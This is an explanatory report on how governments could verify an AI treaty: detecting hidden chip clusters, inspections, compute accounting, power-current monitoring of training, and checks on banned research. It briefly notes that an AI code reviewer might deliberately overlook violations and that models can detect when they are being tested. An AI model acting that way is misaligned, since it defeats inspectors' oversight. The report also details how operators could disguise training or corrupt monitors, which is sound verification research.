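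Electricity records are of limited help in finding AI chips. A constant load of 10 megawatts is unusual, but an estimated 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide draw at least that much, and so do many smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines. Scher and colleagues suggest inspecting every aluminium smelter in case its owner has secretly converted it into a data centre. A load of 100 kilowatts, enough for 100 chips, looks like that of millions of ordinary businesses. Checking these records also requires the local utility's cooperation, which a government breaking the treaty could easily prevent.

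Such a government would probably disguise the building as well. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors could not rule out hidden clusters of even 10,000 to 100,000 chips if a government deliberately concealed them, although a site at the upper end of that range would be difficult to hide.

In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) examined whether a state could secretly run 100,000 H100s on the seabed. Cooling looks manageable, and so does power, since undersea cables already carry more than the 150 to 200 megawatts required. Repairs are the main obstacle. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, something interrupted the run about every three hours. If failures rise in proportion to the number of chips, a cluster of 100,000 would have one about every half hour, and staff could not easily reach the equipment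 to fix even a loose cable. A state could install a lot of spare equipment instead, but that would be very expensive.

Building the seabed site would also attract attention. Perhaps 20 to 30 ships in the world can lay the necessary power cable, and commercial ships carry transponders that others can track. But once the capsules were running, thermal cameras would probably miss them except in shallow, calm water. Teague and colleagues consider the seabed a less likely hiding place than an underground site or one disguised as a factory.

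Baker and colleagues treat satellite images and inspections of suspicious sites as supplements, because a determined state could evade both. It could also split a training run among many small clusters. The draft forbids members to link small clusters to avoid declaring them, but inspectors would have to notice the link. To find hidden chips, Baker and colleagues rely more on tracking chips from the factory and on the people involved, including builders, maintenance staff and engineers. Scher and colleagues rate sales records and whistleblowers as very useful to foreign inspectors, even for clusters of 16 chips. Nobody has tested that judgement, and whether it holds would depend heavily on how much people feared their own government.

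### Getting into a suspected site

Article X of the draft allows challenge inspections based on credible information about dangerous AI work. It is tougher than the Chemical Weapons Convention in some respects. The host would have to open the site within 24 hours of the decision to inspect, whereas the chemical treaty can allow several days. During those hours, officials from another member could search people as well as vehicles leaving the site.

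The draft's weak point is that an inspection needs consensus on an Executive Council whose initial members are the United States and China, so each could block an inspection of its own data centres. The chemical weapons treaty gives an accused government no such veto. Under the draft, both countries are expected to keep gathering intelligence independently, and each could treat the other's veto as grounds for suspicion, but that would leave them roughly where they are now over DeepSeek.

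The draft also allows no more than 20 challenge inspections a year in any one country. If a country had 1,000 buildings that could house a hidden cluster and one of them did, 20 random inspections would have a 2 per cent chance of finding it. So inspectors need good leads, and a government has to be willing to act on them.

The Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University has proposed a way around the second difficulty. Andersson Sundén and colleagues would set up a monitoring network to collect power-grid data, chip export records, patterns in cloud computing use, and any data operators volunteered. An anomaly would automatically trigger an inspection, so no government would have to accuse another. An international inspectorate would also make routine visits to the largest sites.

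The design is based on a database of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties. International organisations used remote monitoring eight or nine times as often as states that inspected each other directly. This suggests that a permanent body can run continuous monitoring better, although such bodies may also have had more sites to watch.

An automatic trigger for inspections would need a very low false-alarm rate. Suppose a country has 1,000 sites that use a lot of electricity, and five of them have hidden AI chips. A trigger that catches four of the five and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest would prompt about 54 inspections, and 50 of them would find nothing. With a false-alarm rate of 0.5 per cent, about five would find nothing. Andersson Sundén and colleagues leave the calibration to later work. Staff who can judge a computing anomaly may be hard to hire, since international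 inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year and senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. A suspected government could also tamper with its power data or refuse to let inspectors in.

### Who wanted verification in 2026, and who objected

In September 2026 the United States proposed a much more modest arrangement with China, in which the two countries would notify each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Washington wanted more transparency between the two leading AI powers (Sedensky, 2026, *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*). U.S. Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said the discussions did not cover export controls on AI chips (Khaama Press, *US Proposes AI Security Hotline With China Ahead of Trump-Xi Summit*).

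Later that month Xi Jinping visited Washington, and the White House announced an agreement to set up a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents. Beijing did not immediately comment, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026). The next exchange in a new dialogue on AI's risks and benefits was due by November, according to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026). An incident channel is a form of self-report, and neither country could use it to count the other's chips.

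Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed placing an independent evaluator inside each laboratory, with continuing access to its training work. The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s* reports that he and other American executives also said development might have to be "paced" if it outran safeguards. New Chinese guidance asks developers to test safety during training but gives outside evaluators no legal right of access. An evaluator inside a laboratory could examine the chips its staff use but would be little help in finding a secret government data centre.

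Researchers at places such as MIRI and RAND made most of the detailed demands for chip registers and inspections, but some Chinese researchers are also interested in verification. On 24 November, a group of Chinese and Western researchers published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), which argues that being able to check commitments could help the two countries cooperate more on shared risks.

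The political resistance is mostly to limits on AI in general. President Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity. Baker and colleagues describe technology lobbyists in Washington arguing that strict safety rules would hand America's lead to China, while the Chinese government retreated from stricter proposals amid talk that failing to develop was the greatest threat to security. Scher and colleagues admit that their plan would give up the American lead, impose costs on industry and risk leaking secrets.

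A more specific objection is that a register of data centres could serve as a list of targets. Baker and colleagues reply that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were, and that deterrence would reduce the risk. That offers some reassurance to two countries that can retaliate against each other, but much less to a country like Iran, whose enemies have bombed nuclear plants it had declared. The MIRI draft would itself allow members to destroy a violator's chips as a last resort.

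## Checking what declared AI chips compute

Inspectors under the INF Treaty measured neutrons to tell the banned SS-20 missile from the permitted SS-25, which had an identical first stage, according to Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem*. AI inspectors have a similar problem. They can count the chips in a data centre, but if the operator says the chips only run inference, which a limit on training would allow, they could not tell by looking at the racks whether that was true.

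Inspectors can test the operator's statement by looking for physical signs of training, or by asking the operator to show what the chips did and checking whether that work accounts for all of the chips' time. In both cases the agreement has to define inference carefully, because developers also use finished models to produce material for training new ones.

### Compute accounting

Compute accounting means checking that declared, permitted uses explain all the work a set of AI chips could have done. The operator declares every job, including the model, code, data, chips and hours involved. Inspectors re-run a random sample of this work on machines they trust, to see whether they get the same results. They then add up the declared work and compare the total with what the chips could have done:

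*unexplained work = work the chips could have done − declared work*

In 30 days, 10,000 H100s running at full speed could perform about 2.6 × 10²⁵ operations. Chips often wait for data or customers' requests, so a realistic total might be 40 per cent of that, or about 10²⁵. If the inspectors' estimate is wrong by 10 per cent, they could overlook 10²⁴ operations, which is enough for a training run at the limit in MIRI's draft treaty. Under a limit of 10²⁶ operations, the same monthly error would take about eight years to add up to a banned run.

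Idle time is the largest uncertainty because it leaves no material for inspectors to measure, unlike missing plutonium, which must still be somewhere. An honest operator with few customers at night may well report that its chips were idle for much of the month. Baker and colleagues suggest checking whether declared jobs ran more slowly than they needed to, and whether the chips used more power than those jobs required. For the first check, inspectors must know how fast a job should run on a given set of machines, which Baker and colleagues list as an unsolved research problem.

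Re-running everything would take as much computing as the original work, so inspectors have to sample. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an operator that has falsified 0.1 per cent of its records. Inspectors who make 3,200 checks have a 96 per cent chance of catching the operator, whether it has a million records or a billion.

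An inspector who wants to re-run a job needs the model, which may be the developer's most valuable secret. Baker and colleagues propose re-running jobs on a small "trusted cluster" of computers, which governments would still have to build. The inspectors would supply and guard the machines so that the operator could not tamper with them. The operator would control everything that left the room, so that inspectors could take out little more than a pass-or-fail verdict.

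Even an honestly reported job may not give exactly the same result when rerun, because chips can add numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding. Inspectors therefore have to accept small mismatches, which a dishonest operator could exploit. An operator might also fabricate records of work that its chips never did. Inspectors would need additional tests to detect this, and researchers have not finished developing them.

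### Shavit's 2023 proposal

Much of this approach comes from *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023). In Shavit's design, the chip's built-in software would copy the part of the model in its memory at random moments and save a hash, a short digital fingerprint of that copy. The copy consists of weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Each set of weights is an almost unique result of the data and settings that produced it.

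The developer would have to keep a transcript of each training run, including its data, settings and intermediate weights. When inspectors found a fingerprint on a chip, the developer would have to produce the transcript that led to it. Inspectors would check that transcript, without seeing the secrets in it, to learn how much computing the run had used and whether its data broke any rules. They could therefore trace a fingerprint from one chip back to a run that had used thousands of chips.

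Inspectors would again need only a sample. Suppose a developer owns 100,000 H100s and uses some of them for a 30-day run of 10²⁵ operations. At full speed the run needs about 3,860 chips, or 3.9 per cent of the total. If each chip saves a fingerprint every ten days on average, any chip in the run has a 95 per cent chance of holding at least one. A randomly chosen chip then has about a 3.67 per cent chance of exposing the run, and for a 90 per cent chance of detection the inspectors need to examine

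*ln(1 − 0.9) ÷ ln(1 − 0.0367) ≈ 62 chips*

every month. Strictly, this works only if the run continues to at least twice the legal limit. Fingerprints from before the run reaches the limit prove nothing, because the developer could lawfully have stopped there.

Shavit estimated that about 232 inspectors, each checking 1,000 chips a year, could detect training runs of 10²⁵ operations anywhere in a world with 10 million fast AI chips. This seemed manageable, since the IAEA had 280 inspectors in 2021. But more chips or a lower limit would require more inspectors. The same calculation gives about 4,700 inspectors for the 20.2 million chips in Epoch AI's estimate and the MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴ operations, if the chips are as fast as Shavit assumed.

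Shavit focused on training and mentioned inference only in a footnote. In 2025, Baker and colleagues extended the re-running method to inference, which matters when an operator claims to run only inference. They also doubted that inspectors could soon rely on logs from chips the operator holds. Researchers have since worked more on instruments outside the chip, and in 2026 published measurements of how well some of them work.

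### Security features in the chip

Inspectors could learn more from a chip's own records than from any outside instrument, including which code the chip ran and which model it held. Many chips already have secure boot, which is meant to stop them from starting with unapproved system software. The approved software could then sign a certificate for every job. Another feature, Confidential Computing, lets several parties run an agreed program on their combined data without showing the data to one another. The UK AI Security Institute has piloted it for confidential safety tests with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software.

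Inspectors who relied on these features would have to trust the companies that designed and made the chip, and trust that the operator had not tampered with it while holding it for months or years. Baker and colleagues call the record of such features mixed at best. In 2020, for example, a graduate student with a laptop broke a security component made by Intel. In 2024, researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in such features from Intel and AMD.

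Manufacturers usually can't fix a hardware flaw after they have made the chip, and Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. The features exist, but they are probably not yet secure enough to use against a government that wants to cheat.

Chips also have simple counters for power, temperature, memory use and similar quantities. Rahman and Tajdari, in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026), read nine of these counters once a second without measurably slowing the chip. A more detailed monitoring method that they cite makes programs take at least 13 times as long.

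*Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) reports that the counters identified training with about 98 per cent accuracy overall, but only 43 per cent under the hardest disguise. The operator's own software reports the readings, so a dishonest operator could falsify them. A national regulator might still find the method useful for companies that mostly intend to comply, because it is cheap.

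### Devices on the network cables

Inspectors could instead monitor the data that enters and leaves a building. Cankaya and colleagues propose a gateway device on every cable between a data centre and the outside world. The device would hash all the traffic and send only the hashes to the inspectors. Inspectors could later pick some hashes at random and require the operator to produce the original data. A secure facility would then repeat the declared inference and check whether the same questions led to the same answers.

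The two sides would not need to trust the same processor. This matters because a survey cited by Cankaya and colleagues found no single method of proving that a chip is free of hidden changes by a highly capable adversary. Passive optical splitters, which divide a beam of light between two fibres, would let the operator see everything sent to the inspectors and confirm that it contained only hashes. Both sides would contribute to any random numbers the device needed, so neither could choose the result.

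The gateway is meant to stop the operator from sending the results of secret training out through the cables. It would not directly prevent the training itself inside the building. A large model also fits on a portable disk, so the plan depends on guards and cameras to make sure nothing leaves another way.

Monitoring the cables between chips would reveal more, since chips that train a model together constantly exchange data. But manufacturers would have to redesign some of the equipment around the chips before inspectors could see all of that traffic. Baker and colleagues point out that encrypted traffic would also be useless to inspectors unless the operator shared the key. The gateway is still a design. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

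### Electric current from a single chip

A chip's electricity use also gives some evidence of what it is computing. Only training updates a model's weights, and the update has a recognisable electrical pattern. If inspectors measure the current with their own probe, they do not need to trust the chip or its software, but they need access to the inside of the server and must protect the probe from tampering.

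Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a probe around the power cables of one H200 chip and sampled the current 10 million times a second. They recorded 930 traces of five seconds each, covering 17 AI models and 25 other kinds of work. A program trained on these traces distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy, even for AI models that were not in its training data.

The researchers then recorded another 680 traces in which they disguised training in four ways. Even when the program had not learned from examples of a disguise, it detected at least 99 per cent of training under three of the four. Under the fourth, it detected 48 to 88 per cent, and at least 98 per cent after the researchers added a rule aimed at the weight updates. The disguises slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent. These results are encouraging, but the researchers tested only four disguises and designed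 the extra rule after seeing which one lowered detection.

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes a program trained only on recordings of a GPU's supply current during permitted work. The program raises an alarm when the current looks different, so an inspector doesn't have to predict how an operator might disguise training. An alarm shows only that the chip did something undeclared, which may have been harmless.

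Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current from one H200. The program flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the five-second windows that contained prohibited training, even when the training was disguised in any of five ways. When it ran continuously, it caught all 188 episodes of training that Kimpson had hidden within declared inference, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

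At that rate, a data centre with a probe on each of 10,000 chips would produce more than 1,100 false alarms an hour. The real rate could be much lower or higher, because the chip was idle for most of the 8.8 hours and ran declared inference for less than half an hour. Kimpson also used a small model with 168 million weights and only three kinds of declared activity. A commercial data centre serves many models to customers whose demands change throughout the day. Inspectors would have to record every permitted type of work.

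The reference recording is also a weak point. If it omits a permitted activity, the alarm will usually stay on whenever the chip does that activity, so inspectors will soon notice the mistake. But if the operator includes prohibited training in the recording, the program may learn to treat training as normal. It can then miss hidden training without raising false alarms, and the monitor will appear to inspectors to be working perfectly.

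Kimpson therefore recommends that inspectors control the recording and spread it over several sessions. When the recording came from a single day, the monitor flagged 29 per cent of the same kind of inference on other days. Inspectors should also run known training on the chip from time to time to check that the monitor flags it. One faulty version flagged only 0.17 per cent of such training. A corrupted monitor can still pass this check by catching obvious training while missing training that looks more like the permitted work.

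### A power meter for the whole building

A single meter on a data centre's power supply would be much less intrusive than a probe in every server. When many chips train a model together, they draw more power while calculating and less while exchanging results, in a cycle that repeats about once a second. Inference has no such steady rhythm, because the mix of customers' requests keeps changing.

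Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated the electricity use of data centres and looked for this rhythm. The timing of a real training run drifts as machines heat up or slow down, so they used a tracking method from sonar and gravitational-wave searches. If the operator did not try to hide the training, the method detected at least 96 per cent of runs from five minutes of data, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. A simpler test for a fixed rhythm detected 98 per cent when the timing was stable but only 23 per cent when it drifted moderately. A meter that takes two readings a second would be enough.

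A day has 288 five-minute periods, so at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, a data centre with no prohibited run would set off about three alarms a day. Kimpson and colleagues therefore developed a second test, which combines the evidence from successive periods and is designed to have a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent per run. In 2,000 simulated days without a prohibited run, it raised three false alarms.

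They also tested eight kinds of concealment. The strongest hid training in up to 73 per cent of the five-minute periods, but over a full day the combined test still detected at least 87 per cent of the runs that used it. Nearly all of the rest would have escaped detection however long the meter ran. In a small experiment with a 30-million-weight model, this concealment required 93 per cent more computing to reach the same result, and a related version required 267 per cent more. A company would be reluctant to pay nearly double for a model, but a government that expected a military advantage might be willing to. Nobody has measured how much extra computing a large model would require.

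The study's main weakness is that all its power data were simulated. Kimpson and colleagues based the simulation of training on published measurements, but they devised the simulation of inference themselves and have not checked it against a real facility. They plan to repeat the work with real groups of chips but do not yet have the equipment. The method also detects a rhythm in power use rather than training itself, so other repetitive work, including some kinds of inference, can cause false alarms.

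### How much hidden work a power meter can exclude

Compute accounting also requires an estimate of how much work the chips did, and their electricity use is a poor guide to it. Every operation uses energy, but the amount depends on the data, the precision of the numbers and the chip's voltage. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) reports that, in measurements on an A100 chip, the most energy-intensive operations used about 25 times as much energy as the least intensive.

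They calculated the largest amount of hidden work that could fit within the uncertainty:

*hidden operations ≤ (uncertainty in the energy of declared work + uncertainty in background power use) ÷ lowest energy cost of one hidden operation*

If the inspectors know the number format of the declared work, they know that each declared operation uses between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), an uncertainty of 1.09 picojoules. The hidden operation that uses the least energy needs about 0.51 picojoules, so each declared operation could hide about two of them. The chip also needs free time to perform the hidden operations, which lowers the total.

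The first two columns of the table show the worst-case results as the inspectors learn or assume more. The last column applies the same percentages to 10,000 H100s over 30 days. It is only an illustration, because the researchers measured single A100s and have not worked out a limit for a whole data centre.

| What the inspectors know or assume | Hidden work they cannot exclude, as a share of the chip's capacity | Equivalent for 10,000 H100s over 30 days |
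|---|---|---|
| Total energy and the number format of declared work | 116% | 3.0 × 10²⁵ operations |
| Also the result of re-running the declared work, at a known clock speed | 34% | 8.8 × 10²⁴ |
| Also that hidden work costs at least as much energy as the language-model components tested | 7.1% | 1.8 × 10²⁴ |
| Also that the chip stayed in use throughout | 5.9% | 1.5 × 10²⁴ |

The first figure exceeds 100 per cent because chips can perform less precise operations faster than the declared ones. It is a theoretical maximum that may be impossible to reach. In an experiment, the researchers hid work equal to 41 per cent of the chip's capacity without using more energy than the declared work alone might use.

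The later rows depend on conditions that inspectors can't yet meet. Re-running declared work helps only if inspectors know the clock speed at which the operator's chips ran, and there is no usable way to observe it. Without knowing that speed, the figure stays at about 100 per cent. Even the lowest figure would allow a run to exceed MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ operations in about 20 days, although a run of 10²⁶ would take more than five years. Power readings are therefore much better for detecting training than for putting an upper limit on how much hidden work the chips could have done.

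### What governments could verify, and when

*Verification for International AI Governance*, a report by Harack, Trager and colleagues led by researchers at the University of Oxford, assesses which kinds of AI agreement governments could check. For rules about computation in data centres, its answer is "No" for an agreement that began today and "Yes" after five years of serious effort. One version of the plan would require special verification hardware in data centres and a separate data centre, checked by both sides, where they could run tests on secret models.

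These verdicts are expert judgements, but Harack and colleagues deliberately made pessimistic assumptions. They assumed that developers could spread training across many small sites with little loss of efficiency, and that better methods would quickly reduce the computing needed for a given ability. They also assumed that armies and intelligence agencies would use AI for secret work, and that a treaty might have to cover it.

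The 2026 measurements only partly support the "Yes". They show that inspectors can recognise training on one chip under laboratory conditions, and might be able to recognise it from a building's power meter. No one has shown that these methods work in a large data centre whose operator is trying to defeat them. Baker and colleagues think that, to keep the margin of error small, inspectors might need a sensor or network device for every data-centre AI chip. That means millions of devices, which would take time to manufacture.

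Rules on AI-enabled weapons are harder to verify. Harack and colleagues rated verification as "very limited" today and only "limited" after five years of work. A drone may carry its AI model on board, and its owner has strong military reasons to keep rivals from examining it. Help Net Security adds that nothing visible in a model's weights or code shows whether it would escalate a conflict or obey an order it should refuse. Governments could perhaps track how much computing each country uses for military AI, but they still would not know what the model in a particular weapon would do.

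## Checking a ban on AI research itself

AI would still improve even if inspectors could find every large cluster of chips and recognise every training run, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing power. Scher and colleagues therefore included limits on research in MIRI's draft treaty, although they call such limits "normally a bad idea".

The computing needed falls threefold a year on average, but some of that progress comes in sudden jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2, or nearly two years of average progress. Governments could lower a computing limit each year to keep up with steady progress, but a jump like that might come without warning. An approach other than deep learning might need so few chips that the limit would hardly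 matter.

### What researchers can do with eight chips

Peter Barnett, who helped write the MIRI draft, estimated in 2025 how much computing it took to develop the new methods used in two leading models of 2024, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Scher (2026) reports in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that about half of the innovations took less than the equivalent of eight H100s, or around 10²¹ operations in total. Eight H100s running at half their peak speed would perform that many operations in about 35 hours.

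The draft would let anyone keep 16 H100s without declaring them, so about half of the research behind those models would have fallen outside its chip rules. Scher, the draft's first author, knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of eight chips in the world.

But Barnett's figure counts innovations, not how much each one helped, and small experiments are often misleading about that. Scher cites Jeff Dean and Noam Shazeer of Google as saying that many ideas work well in small tests and then disappoint in large ones. Gundlach and colleagues found in 2025 that the benefit of several of the most important innovations depends on the size of the training run. A secret team with eight chips might therefore end up with a long list of promising ideas and no way to tell which ones matter. Finding out would require a larger cluster, which inspectors are more likely to find. It is not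 publicly known how much a shortage of computing power holds back research at the leading companies.

Research also needs people, and few have the skills. Scher's preferred estimate is tens of thousands, within a range from thousands, counting only technical staff at the leading AI companies, to tens of millions, counting every software engineer. He also guesses that a criminal ban would cut worldwide effort on advancing the most capable AI to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level, because most people obey the law and investors would leave. If 20,000 people do such work now, that would leave the equivalent of 200 to 2,000. He calls the guess speculative, and it depends on whether people expect the authorities to enforce the ban.

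### The draft treaty and the 28 mechanisms

Article VIII of the MIRI draft restricts research, and Article IX deals with checking compliance. The draft lets scientists do controlled research under monitoring and requires each government to prohibit and prevent banned research. The restrictions cover work that advances general-purpose AI towards superintelligence and work that would undermine the checks, such as methods for spreading one training run across many small sites. Narrow applications such as self-driving cars stay legal. To check compliance, inspectors could interview researchers and place auditors inside organisations, and governments could gather intelligence and encourage whistleblowers.

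Scher leaves open which research a treaty should ban and asks how governments could check a ban wherever they drew the line. He lists 28 mechanisms, five of which, including training for researchers and tighter security for existing algorithms, make violations less likely but do not gather evidence.

| Target | Mechanisms in Scher's catalogue |
|---|---|
| Secret projects (8) | Whistleblowers; intelligence on known high-risk targets; intelligence to find unknown ones; interviews; international search warrants; public orders from leaders to comply; lie detection; sting operations |
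| Declared organisations (12) | AI-assisted code review; resident auditors; monitoring software on work devices; checks on chip design tools; checks on chip factories; signed attestations; pre-registration of research plans; review before publication; training for researchers; record-keeping; tests for unexplained gains in ability; controlled workplaces |
| Declared chips (5) | Review of training for new methods; monitoring of inference content; review of training data; monitoring for banned experiments; limiting chips to approved models |
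| Spread of know-how (3) | Preventing the development of AI that can do AI research; preventing its spread; protecting algorithms and data |

He considers three kinds of possible violators: governments with secret projects, established developers that generally obey the law, and academics or small groups with few resources. Most of the mechanisms for declared organisations would not work against a secret government laboratory. He ranked the mechanisms informally by cost and benefit, and nobody has tried them together.

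### Finding people who know about a secret project

Scher ranks whistleblowers first among ways to detect secret projects. Governments could offer them anonymous reporting channels, rewards, and asylum for themselves and their families. He models the rewards on the US Securities and Exchange Commission's programme under the Dodd-Frank Act, which pays informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. An AI treaty would need to fund rewards another way, because a government caught running a secret project is unlikely to pay a fine.

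The chance that someone reports a project depends on how many people know about it. Suppose each of them has an independent 2 per cent chance of reporting it in any year. If 200 people know, the chance that at least one reports it within the year is 98 per cent. With 50 people the chance is 64 per cent, and with ten it is 18 per cent.

Real conspirators are not independent, because a government can choose them for loyalty and threaten their relatives. The Soviet biological weapons programme had about 65,000 staff and still ran for years before a senior scientist defected. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes relatively simple and ready to use, but say their effectiveness is unclear for this reason.

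Rewards may also attract false reports, so inspectors need a way to test what an informant tells them. Scher suggests search warrants approved by an international judge whom the host country had accepted in advance. A search has a fair chance of finding evidence, because researchers usually write down their ideas and experiments. The host country could still refuse entry. No government has yet used the comparable right to request a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

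Interviews can reach people who would never volunteer information. The Chemical Weapons Convention already lets inspectors question staff at a site. Fifty interviewers, each seeing two people a day for 200 days a year, could question 20,000 AI researchers. Questioning ten million software engineers in a year would take 25,000 interviewers, so the method is practical only while the relevant skills stay rare.

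The obvious weakness of interviews is that people can lie. Baker and colleagues hope that inconsistencies between accounts would reveal a violation, which is more likely if many people have to remember the same cover story. Scher suggests that a researcher's own country might oversee the interview to guard against misconduct by the interviewers. That would reassure the country, but a scientist on a secret government project is very unlikely to describe it in front of government officials.

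Lie detectors don't solve this problem yet. The US National Research Council concluded in 2003 that science had not shown polygraph tests to be reliable for screening, although the CIA and the National Security Agency require all their staff to take them. Suppose 100 of 20,000 researchers are breaking the ban, and a test catches 80 per cent of liars but wrongly flags 10 per cent of honest people. The test would flag 80 violators and 1,990 innocent researchers. Scher would treat a flag only as a reason to look further, but that would still mean investigating more than 2,000 people.

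### Auditors and automated code review

At declared organisations, inspectors can watch the work directly. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978, and Scher proposes doing the same at AI developers. An auditor in the building every day can attend meetings, ask why a team has been renamed and notice when a respected researcher stops turning up. The inspectorate would employ the auditors, so the company could not pick a lenient one, as the factories in Gujarat could.

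But a company can move a research project to a subsidiary or a rented office overnight, which it cannot do with a reactor. A handful of auditors also cannot read everything that thousands of engineers produce, much of which AI now writes. According to Hindustan Times' *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?*, Claude wrote more than four-fifths of the code that Anthropic published in May 2026.

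Scher therefore also wants an AI system to screen all the code, experiment logs and research documents at high-risk organisations. It would report only findings relevant to compliance, such as a new training algorithm, so human inspectors would not see the organisations' other secrets. Programmers already use automated tools, including Anthropic's Claude Code Review and Cursor's Bugbot, to look for errors and security flaws in code. Developers could adapt some of these tools to look for banned research.

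Inspectors would first have to establish that the tool had seen all the code, because a company could submit its official code for review and keep a different version elsewhere. The tool could also miss violations in the code it did see. An engineer might trick it with misleading comments, it might not recognise an unfamiliar idea, or it might deliberately overlook violations. Inspectors could plant known examples of banned code to measure how often the tool misses them, but the results would be a poor guide to whether it would catch ideas nobody had thought of.

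Scher considers automated review one of the best ways to monitor declared organisations, but it isn't ready to use. Record-keeping is easier to introduce. Companies would keep meeting notes, code changes and computing logs and hand over selected records on request. They could also digitally sign each version of their code so that they could not secretly rewrite it before an audit.

### Looking for unfamiliar methods in approved training

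A secret team that finds a better training method on a small cluster will eventually want to use it on a large one. Under the MIRI draft, the team would probably have to use a monitored cluster and get approval for the run. Developers would submit their code, and inspectors would check, probably with automated tools, that it used only methods on an approved list. An unknown method would be evidence that someone had done banned research, even if nobody had found the laboratory.

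An unfamiliar algorithm would be a clue, like a particle of enriched uranium on a nuclear inspector's swab. Either could have an innocent origin. A developer might have come up with the algorithm while preparing a lawful training run.

Scher thinks this review would be especially valuable, and it fits the evidence on scale well. Inspectors probably can't catch a team testing an idea on eight chips, but they can make the idea much less useful by keeping it off the big clusters. The review can't cover a team that both discovers a method and uses it in secret data centres.

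Inspectors would also need a reliable list of the methods already in use when the ban began. Companies would have many they had never published, and unless they disclosed these to the inspectors, they could pass off a new method as an old trade secret. Some of the improvement in AI also comes from better training data instead of better code. Researchers have proposed ways to prove which data went into a model, but these are not ready, and inspectors would still have to decide when a better collection of textbooks counts as a banned improvement.

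Inspectors could also test finished models. If a treaty holds computing steady and stops research, new models should not get much better, so a sudden gain would need an explanation, like missing plutonium in a material balance. The comparison is loose because nobody can accurately predict a model's capability from the computing, data and methods used to build it. Models can also increasingly detect when they are being tested. Scher would treat a surprising score only as a reason to investigate.

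### Signed statements and registered plans

Self-report is much cheaper. Scher suggests that at least five employees from different divisions of each high-risk organisation should regularly sign a statement that it has no banned research under way or planned. The proposal follows the American law that makes executives certify their company's accounts. Requiring five signatures makes cheating harder, since a company would have to persuade all five people to risk prison or keep some of them ignorant, though hiding a small project from them may not be hard. Scher expects attestations to be ineffective against a highly competent adversary.

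A second form of self-report is pre-registration, in which researchers describe a planned project to the inspectorate and wait for a ruling. American universities already do this for experiments on people, and drug companies do it for clinical trials. An automated system could answer much faster than an ethics committee. Pre-registration is mainly useful for stopping honest researchers from breaking the rules by accident, since anyone planning to break them deliberately would not report the work.

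Pre-registration would still help inspectors later. If they found banned work that was registered, the inspectorate must have misjudged the plan. If the work was unregistered, the researchers could hardly say they had misunderstood the rules. An auditor could also compare the code and computing logs with the registered plans, and ask about any experiment that matched none of them.

Both methods therefore depend on the others. An employee who has signed a false statement has a reason to go to a whistleblower channel before someone else does, but only if the channel exists and the employee thinks investigators might find out anyway.

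Another difficulty is that scientists often cannot predict what an experiment will lead to, so a scientist who reports a plan honestly may still make a banned discovery. Governments have dealt with this by controlling publication. The US Atomic Energy Act makes information on nuclear weapon design secret by default, and the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government block the publication of sensitive patent applications. Reviewing AI research before publication would slow the spread of a discovery, but the researchers who made it would still know about it.

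### When copies of a model do the research

Whistleblowing, interviews and attestations all depend on people doing the research. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that its AI systems were completing 26 per cent of its internal AI research and development with only general direction from staff, up from 1 per cent in March. The Greek news site InfoCom reported in October that the figures appear in a paper by the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark and others, writing in a personal capacity. They argue that full automation could add the equivalent of millions of researchers to the few thousand who now develop the most advanced models.

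Clark sees a 60 per cent chance that an AI system will be able to build its own successor without human help by the end of 2028, according to the Hindustan Times. The paper acknowledges that limited hardware, tasks that are hard to automate or diminishing returns could prevent a runaway acceleration. But even before AI replaces every human researcher, a ban becomes harder to check because fewer people are left who could report a violation. A secret project that once needed 200 scientists might need only ten people to look after the machines. On the earlier assumption of a 2 per cent chance per person, the yearly chance of a report would fall from 98 to 18 per cent. Those ten might also be security staff, who would not appear on a list of AI researchers.

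Automation also weakens the technical checks on chips. An AI system doing research runs as inference, which a limit on training allows. A power meter that can detect training could not distinguish automated research from ordinary lawful use, at least until the systems trained something. To detect the research, inspectors would have to look at what the models were reading and writing.

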